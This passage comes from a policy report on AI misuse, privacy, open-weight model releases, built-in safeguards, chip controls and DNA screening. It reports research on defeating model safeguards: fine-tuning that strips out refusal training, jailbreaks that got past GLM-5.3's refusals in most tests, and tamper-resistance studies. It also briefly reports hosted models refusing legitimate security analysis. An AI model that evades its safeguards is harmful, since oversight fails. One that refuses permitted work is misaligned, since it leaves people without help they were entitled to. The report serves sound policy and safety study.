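Identity checks create further records. The Cato Institute objects to AI know-your-customer rules partly because of the poor results it attributes to the Bank Secrecy Act, and partly because the logs would be worth stealing. A company that does security work would have to describe its tasks to its AI provider, and those descriptions could reveal which of its clients have unrepaired flaws. Records from thousands of such companies would give a thief a list of targets. The Cato Institute also expects regulators to want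 the logs kept for a long time, since banks must keep their records for five years.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had breached a customer-support contractor and might have obtained photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent the photos to dispute a decision about their age. A similar breach at an AI provider could also link users' identity documents to their conversations. A company can reduce the damage by deleting documents once it has checked them, but a rule that requires it to keep records for investigators limits how much it can delete.

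Security lapses have also exposed users' conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

The chilling argument is harder to test, because nobody can count the questions people decide not to ask. Cato expects security researchers, academics and journalists to stop asking how exploits work if they know the government may review their queries, or to switch to open-weight models that no American company can monitor. The best-known related evidence is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Many readers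 apparently stayed away even though reading the articles was legal. Interest in terrorism may have been falling for other reasons, although Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects.

Chatbot users may not yet feel watched. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, up to 75% of respondents did not know that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations, according to TechRadar. Monitoring can't deter people who haven't heard of it, so any chilling effect would grow as cases like the one in Florida become better known. People who learn that hosts report users may also move their most worrying conversations to a private machine, where nobody will notice them.

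### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor signed the first state law protecting private computing on 16 April 2025. Its central rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is that government actions restricting people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) describes such an interest as one of the highest order that the state can't protect by less restrictive means. Its examples include acting against fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

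Montanans could use the law to challenge a state or city ban on home AI servers, or a licence requirement for running open-weight models. A court would ask whether a milder measure would work, such as punishing fraud instead of restricting computers. But a narrow ban on software made to produce fake nudes of real people might well pass that test.

Montana's protection also has large gaps. It binds only the government, so Apple can still reject an app and Anthropic can still ban a customer. It does not override federal law, including export controls or a federal identity-check rule for cloud companies. It does not limit who may read a conversation, so it would not have protected ChatGPT users from the order in the New York Times case. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls Montana the first place in the world to enact such a right.

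Similar efforts followed in 2025, when New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution and Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill.

### Victims' rights and the criminal law

A child who would be shown in an abuse image, or a woman whose classmate wants to make a fake nude of her, also has a claim to privacy, and a provider that detects the request can protect that privacy by refusing to make the image. Supporters of local models can reply that they defend private conversation, not the right to harm other people. The distinction is fair, but running a model locally hides everything its owner does with it, whether that is asking medical questions or making abuse images.

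Fraud is still a crime when the model that wrote the email runs on a private machine. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It does not cover someone who makes such an image and keeps it private.

A Wisconsin case shows the reach and limits of the criminal law. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children who did not exist. Instagram had reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children after he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy. If he had never sent anyone an image, the police might not have found him. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision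 protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing the images and sending obscene material to a minor proceed, and the prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

### Private processing on somebody else's servers

People can get some of the privacy of a local model without buying hardware. The simplest way is zero retention, in which the host promises not to store prompts or answers. This kept some OpenAI customers' data out of the New York Times case, but OpenAI offers it only to businesses that use its API. Customers have to trust the host, since they can't see what it stores. Zero retention also removes the records that providers need to find misuse across conversations, which is why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5.

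Sealed processing relies less on trust, because the server's design stops the operator from reading requests. Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. It works in five steps:

1. Each server's security chip signs a statement of exactly which software the server is running.
2. The phone checks this statement against a public log of the software that Apple has released. It won't send data to a server running anything else.
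3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data. Apple's administrators can't log in to look, and the server can send out only a fixed set of technical measurements.
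5. When the server restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its storage, so nobody can recover leftovers.

Apple publishes the server software so outside researchers can check that it behaves as promised. A warrant for someone's conversations would therefore produce nothing unless Apple changed the software, and the change would appear in a public log.

The user still has to trust the hardware. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on similar protections from Intel and AMD. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read traffic between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the data center's owner has and an outside hacker seldom does. Apple uses its own chips, which the researchers did not test.

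Sealed processing removes much of what a host uses to find misuse. The server can still run a classifier on each request and refuse those it flags, because this happens inside the sealed machine. But staff can't read a suspicious conversation, compare accounts or report a user to the police. Under this design, Anthropic's classifier would still have blocked the request about the chikungunya virus, but nobody would have read the documents that led staff to the rest of the network. OpenAI's classifier might have refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests, but its employees would not have seen the conversations they debated.

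A host could allow exceptions, for example by having the server send out any conversation that the classifier flags as an imminent threat. Researchers could see this rule in the published software, so users would know when the server could disclose their conversations. Users would have to accept that the classifier makes mistakes, and a government could press the host to widen the rule, as critics feared with Apple's photo-scanning plan.

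The table compares the options. It assumes that a sealed service has no such exception.

| | Ordinary hosted account | Zero retention | Sealed processing | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the host's staff read conversations?** | Yes | Not afterwards, if the host keeps its promise | Not without defeating the design | There is no host |
| **What can police get from the host?** | Conversations and account details | Account details | At most, account details | Nothing |
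| **Can the host refuse a request?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, automatically | No |
| **Can the host connect misuse across conversations?** | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| **Can the user remove the model's safeguards?** | No | No | No | Yes, with open weights |

A host that uses sealed processing keeps most of its power to prevent harm from misuse that is visible in a single request, such as a demand for a fake nude. Sealed processing is much weaker against operations like the network of invented dating profiles, where each conversation looked innocent. Someone who wants privacy for a diary or medical questions could therefore use a sealed service without gaining the ability to remove a model's safeguards.

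Users of a sealed service still depend on its host, which chooses the model, can withdraw it, and can refuse legitimate work. Hosted models refused such work when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack. The staff also wanted to keep stolen credentials away from other companies. Sealed processing could have done that, but only a model under their own control also freed them from a host's refusals.

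## Deciding whether to publish weights, and safeguards built into them

People who want a model that no host can change or withdraw need one whose weights a developer has published. The developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

### Why publication is the last point of control

A company that hosts a model can fix weaknesses in its safeguards after release. When Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every customer. A developer that finds the same weakness in a published model can replace the file on its own page with a safer version, but people who already have the first version can keep it, and those who plan to misuse it will keep it. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

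Before publishing weights, a developer has to test what others could turn the model into, as well as the model it has built. Strangers can train it further, connect it to tools and use more computing power on each task, and they may do so years later with better methods. OpenAI attempted such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, training the model to be as capable as its staff could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The trained model might add slightly to what other open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, though they cover only the methods its staff knew that summer.

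### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of OpenAI's comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. This added part is the marginal risk. An analyst estimates it in six steps, shown here for scam emails:

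1. Identify the threat, such as criminals who send emails tailored to each victim.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, since criminals already write such emails by hand.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

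Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published studies of misuse, including phishing and biological weapons. Most skipped some of the steps, and the group concluded that the research was too thin to show how much risk open models added.

How much the published weights of GLM-5.3 help an attacker depends on which models the attacker can already use. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completes nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3 in six hours. That is a large increase for an attacker limited to models anyone can download. GLM-5.3 adds nothing for someone who already has Mythos 5, but Anthropic gives that model only to vetted partners.

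The test can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If five releases in a row each multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.2, each looks like a small step from the one before, but together they multiply the chance by 1.2^5, or about 2.5. An analyst can catch this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a political dispute in Washington over open weights. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American models by distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials reportedly wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

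In a 24 July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a group of technology companies urged the government not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, as well as Google and OpenAI, which joined over the first weekend.

The signatories say that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights they release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. They add that closed models can also fail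 or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in supports the argument that defenders need capable models.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not prevent misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

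Amodei also proposed that the US keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He acknowledged that this testing would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

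He disputed the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology, for example, an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years.

Both sides oppose a ban and accept some testing, but they differ mainly on timing. Amodei wants tests before release, while the signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company that hosts its model can still act after harm occurs, but once it has published the weights, that harm can only inform decisions about later models. This is a good reason to test first, especially in biology. The case for waiting for evidence of harm is stronger in software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, though many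 devices never get the fixes.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar ones. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His doubt about US-only limits seems justified because the leading open-weight models come mostly from China, though it applies less to measures that reach Chinese developers. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, attackers would have had to use a considerably weaker model until another company caught up.

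### Who gains from restrictions

Many people suspect that closed developers have a commercial motive. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In the same article, Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, calls the timing "very suspicious" because American companies began to call for slower AI development just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price.

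The Next Web points out that Anthropic also has its own grievance, since the White House has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Amodei's measures on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, though he opposes a ban that would protect American companies from those rivals.

OpenAI's public position has shifted. In July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", Fortune (2026) reported, and the company signed the letter soon afterwards. On 17 August, three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A person can consistently oppose a ban and worry about a particular model, but a government would act differently depending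 on which statement it followed.

The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells hardware that runs open-weight models, and cloud companies can sell access to models that others paid to train. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against evidence from people who sell neither, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.3.

### What Z.ai did before publishing GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to the model card, the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during further training. In The Standard's Reuters report *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety reasons for delaying a release of weights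 before.

Z.ai used the time to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments so they could help evaluate the model. It described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users and started a program to audit open-source software.

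Refusal training is the only one of these protections that stays with a downloaded copy, and anyone who holds the model's weights can remove it cheaply. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even in an unmodified copy. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and also tested its own product, so independent testers should repeat the comparison.

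The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze. The licence lets almost anyone use and modify the model freely, but companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to it. This condition affects only a few cloud companies and does not restrict individual users. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which can also build working exploits, has no such condition. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the larger model.

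The delay gave Z.ai's partners eleven days to look for flaws with the model before attackers could use it. The partners for Mythos Preview had almost five months. Z.ai's model card mostly covers benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, so it doesn't show what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model in response. A developer could learn more by hosting a model for several months and studying how customers misuse it before publishing the weights, but it would lose some of the attention that a quick release brings.

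### Rules on release in the US, the EU and China

The United States, the EU and China do not appear to ban publishing weights as such. Moonshot and Mistral both published models with at least a trillion parameters in autumn 2026.

No U.S. federal law appears to require a developer to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict their release yet. Export controls generally do not cover software that is already public. In January 2025, the Commerce Department placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control but exempted open ones. It dropped the whole rule that May.

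California's 2025 AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether open or closed. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, but they do not need permission to release it. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, so federal policy could change.

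Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation. This exemption doesn't cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, whose developers must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

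The European Commission can fine a developer and require it to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work on a hosted model, but with published weights it would reach only the copies that the developer or a cooperating website still controls. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less, so the person who does it would not take on a provider's duties.

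**China.** The main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't seem to cover uploading weights to a foreign site such as Hugging Face. China's AI safety framework, updated in 2025, discusses the risks of open models but is not binding, so Z.ai's delay looks voluntary.

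### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, to compare otherwise similar models.

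The filter first checked each document against a list of terms related to biological threats and kept documents that passed. A classifier then decided which of the flagged documents to remove, so that harmless biology texts could stay even if they shared some vocabulary with dangerous ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation of training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed everything the list flagged.

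The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of related text, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them.

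This is a strong result, but the attack used little computing. By the formula used earlier for fine-tuning, it took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations,

or about three and a half hours on one chip at full speed. A government could afford much more. Filtering mainly helps against people who lack specialist text and the expertise to select it. The study also used small models, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from the general biology it has learned.

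Filters also make mistakes, and a large model may learn a good deal from a few dangerous documents that get through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reserving some of a model's weights for one subject and training the model so that documents labelled with that subject change only those weights. Deleting the reserved weights then removed much of what the model knew about the subject, including some of what it had learned from mislabelled documents. In a test that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

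The method would let a developer publish the version without the reserved weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. In July 2026, Amodei described related work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. However, the biology test was far below the scale of a frontier model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

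Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) let a simulated attacker fine-tune a copy of the model in each round of training, then adjusted the original so that the attack achieved less. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated such tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes, such as a different random seed, were enough to defeat safeguards that had looked durable. The original tests had partly measured how well each safeguard handled the particular attacks its designers had tried. An attacker can try as many variations as he likes on his own copy without anyone noticing.

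*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), to which AISI researchers contributed, lists 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and tracking models after release. For example, researchers still lack reliable ways to measure how much tampering a model can withstand or to track the modified copies that spread after a release. Until they solve these problems, developers can't credibly guarantee that a published model will stay safe.

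### The limits of built-in safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They partly countered this by adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it handles the forbidden subject. But the combination failed when an attacker both supplied documents and trained the model further. Filtering still means the user has to find and recognise the right documents, which is a greater obstacle for a novice than for a trained biologist, who may already have them and needs help of another kind.

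Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because most users don't need detailed knowledge about dangerous viruses, which is fairly separate from what they do need, while finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming skill. A developer who removed everything useful to hackers would also remove much of what makes a model good at writing and repairing code. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, yet by the companies' own figures the model scored well above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The companies ran their tests separately, so the exact difference is unreliable, but the filter clearly did not prevent the model from learning to hack. Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3's progress also suggests that hacking skill can develop through programming practice after the main training run, when a filter on the original data no longer helps.

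Finally, an attacker can choose among all published models. If ten developers filter their data and an eleventh does not, the attacker can download the eleventh model. Filtering by the other ten then delays him only if their models are more capable, and only until an unfiltered model catches up. Similarly, anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2, which CAISI found more likely than American models to answer sensitive biological questions, can keep it even if every later model is filtered.

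## Controls on chips, materials and targets

Data filtering can't change models that are already public, and cloud customer checks don't apply to a machine the attacker owns. But most serious harms require more than a model's answers. The attacker needs chips to run the model, and then has to obtain DNA, get into a computer or persuade somebody to move money. Chip makers, DNA suppliers, software companies and banks can interfere with these steps without knowing which model the attacker used.

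In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limits on who can build or use a dangerous capability become harder to maintain as more developers can afford to train models that have it. They conclude that governments should also prepare for its spread. Preparation can mean avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or repairing the damage afterwards. Screening DNA orders and patching software fit this description, but chip controls don't quite, because they try to limit who has the capability.

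### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation lets a computer prove to somebody elsewhere what it is and what software it started with. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's data-center chips. In outline:

1. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip at the factory.
2. The person checking sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, so that the chip's owner can't replay an old answer.
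3. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and puts the results in a report with the random number.
4. The chip signs the report with a secret key.
5. The checker uses Nvidia's certificates to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the measurements with an approved list.

The computer's main processor can produce a similar report on the operating system and other software. Cloud customers use these reports to check a rented machine before they send it private data. A regulator would instead ask owners to prove something about their own machines, which is harder because the owner has physical access to the chip.

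Attestation also doesn't reveal a user's intent. A server running GLM-5.3 would give the same report whether its user wanted to repair a program or attack one. To control requests, a regulator would have to approve only software with a built-in filter and require chips to block anything else. Private servers would then work like iPhones, where Apple approves every app.

### Rules built into chips

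*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, builds on FlexHEG, a design that would add a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof casing, to check how the owner uses the chip. The paper proposes three starting rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware. Chips would also have to check in at regular intervals, and those that missed a check-in would lose some abilities but keep working.

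Only the second rule would directly affect someone who runs a model locally. It is hard to reconcile with publishing weights, because anyone who has the published file can load it onto a chip that doesn't enforce the rule. The other two rules would let a government see who trains large models, much as a cloud company's records do, and would also cover private data centers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the engineering readiness of twenty such mechanisms. The table gives six of them, and its last column adds what each could do about a privately owned machine.

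| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Effect on a privately owned machine |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Deployable now | Can prevent the sale, but not later use |
| Registry of advanced chips | Near-term | Could show who bought the machine |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show where the chip is, but not what it does |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Could reveal a large training run |
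| Licences that expire and slow or stop the chip | Needs research and development | Could disable a new chip whose owner can't defeat the lock |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No effect on running a finished model |

One rating is already out of date. Ansari noted that Nvidia's protected mode did not support work spread over several chips, but by August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a system that encrypts the links between chips and lets an outsider verify all of it. Counting operations is further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to spread, so a program that started in December 2026 would take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

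### Old chips, gaming cards and offline machines

New rules would not change chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, when governments regulated new production and waited for old stocks to run out. The comparison works reasonably well for frontier training, where developers want the newest chips, but badly for local inference, because better models keep coming out for old hardware. GLM-5.3, for example, runs on clusters that ran GLM-5.2.

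Nvidia's attestation works only on data-center parts, not on consumer gaming cards, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) note in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They built a weaker software substitute that identifies a chip from tiny differences in how long its parts take to read memory. On an RTX 5090, these timing differences stayed stable through six hours of heavy use. But their test distinguished only two chips, which were different models, and an owner can refuse to run the program.

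Licensing can cover offline machines because a chip can check a signed licence without a connection, and the owner can renew it periodically by physical delivery. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its speed when the licence expired. On eight workstation cards, GLM-5.2 would then generate less than one token a second.

However, the owner could attack the lock. Ansari thinks protection need not be perfect if, for most companies and criminals, evasion costs more than compliance, and if tampering by a state leaves evidence for inspectors. States can take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but not thousands. This is reassuring about secret training runs but less so about local misuse, since four or eight unlocked chips are enough to run a large model.

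Whoever controls the licences could also use them against competitors, political opponents or whole countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore proposes approval by several governments for any shutdown, public logs that nobody can secretly alter, rules that expire unless renewed, and seats on the oversight body for civil-society groups. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also make a quick response to misuse unlikely. Ansari adds that chip-importing countries would resent giving a few producing states power over their computers.

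### Tracking where chips are

Location checks have come closest to actual use. A server sends a chip a challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = ½ × response time × 200,000 km per second.

A chip that answers a server within 0.79 milliseconds must be within 79 km of it. Alpay and Alpay used 168 measuring points to place a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. A smuggler could leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place, so the server must also identify which chip is replying. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an owner with the right equipment might extract a chip's secret key, and suggest identifying chips by manufacturing differences instead. Their method recognised 24 Nvidia H200s correctly 98.8% of the time,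 and every time when it used the better of two runs. They still need to test it on far more chips, at different temperatures and over time.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it a poor defence against smuggling for that reason. The software can't switch a chip off. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that its cryptographic attestation works only on the two newest generations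 of chips.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be tracked. It is one of the three bills due to go into the annual defence package, according to Eastland, but Congress had not yet passed the package in early December. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause in *The Chip Security Act* saying that nothing in it requires a kill switch. The Act could therefore slow the supply of chips to smugglers, but it would not affect a machine bought and used legally in the US.

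### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A model can describe a virus, but somebody has to make it, and people usually order long pieces of custom DNA from a company. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, an executive at one such company, explains how responsible suppliers screen orders. They compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

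For years the main standards for screening synthetic DNA orders were voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. It will take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports several criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that the policy covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, and that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it leaves out machines already in laboratories and ways of modifying organisms that need no custom DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must implement much of the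 policy without enough new funding.

A privately funded buyer can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory for all gene-synthesis suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, urges Congress to pass legislation of this kind in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

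The UK published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties across the EU, but it appears not to have become law by late 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence suppliers elsewhere, because companies that want to sell in the US will have to meet them.

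Even when suppliers screen orders, they can miss dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, Esvelt's group ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. AI can make screening harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles anything in the databases. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that many redesigned toxins got past the screening software. After an update by its makers, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did this test on computers and made none of the proteins.

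US DNA screening standards were due to change on 13 October 2026 so that suppliers would look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences. Eleven days before, the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, describes its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met both targets, a determined buyer could look for one of the rest, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers are weak.

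### Fixing software before attackers reach it

Software companies can reduce the harm from a hacking model by fixing the flaws it would find. The best public evidence on how well AI does this comes from a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, the competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. In its first six months, to October 2025, Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed all of them.

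These counts are small compared with the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing's partners found with Mythos Preview, but they include fixes as well as discoveries. A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and publish it. Early access for defenders is therefore most useful when the provider also funds or supplies help with repairs.

Owners then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the ones that let staff log in from home, were fully fixed within the year. The median repair took 32 days. The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took about five days on average to exploit the flaws it tracked in 2023. These figures cover different flaws, but the large gap suggests that installing updates automatically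 would do more good than finding more flaws.

### Stopping payments

A bank may be able to stop a payment even when the scam email behind it is convincing. It can compare the name a customer typed with the name on the receiving account, hold an unusual payment for checks, or freeze money that has already arrived. British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two-thirds of what criminals tried to take, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

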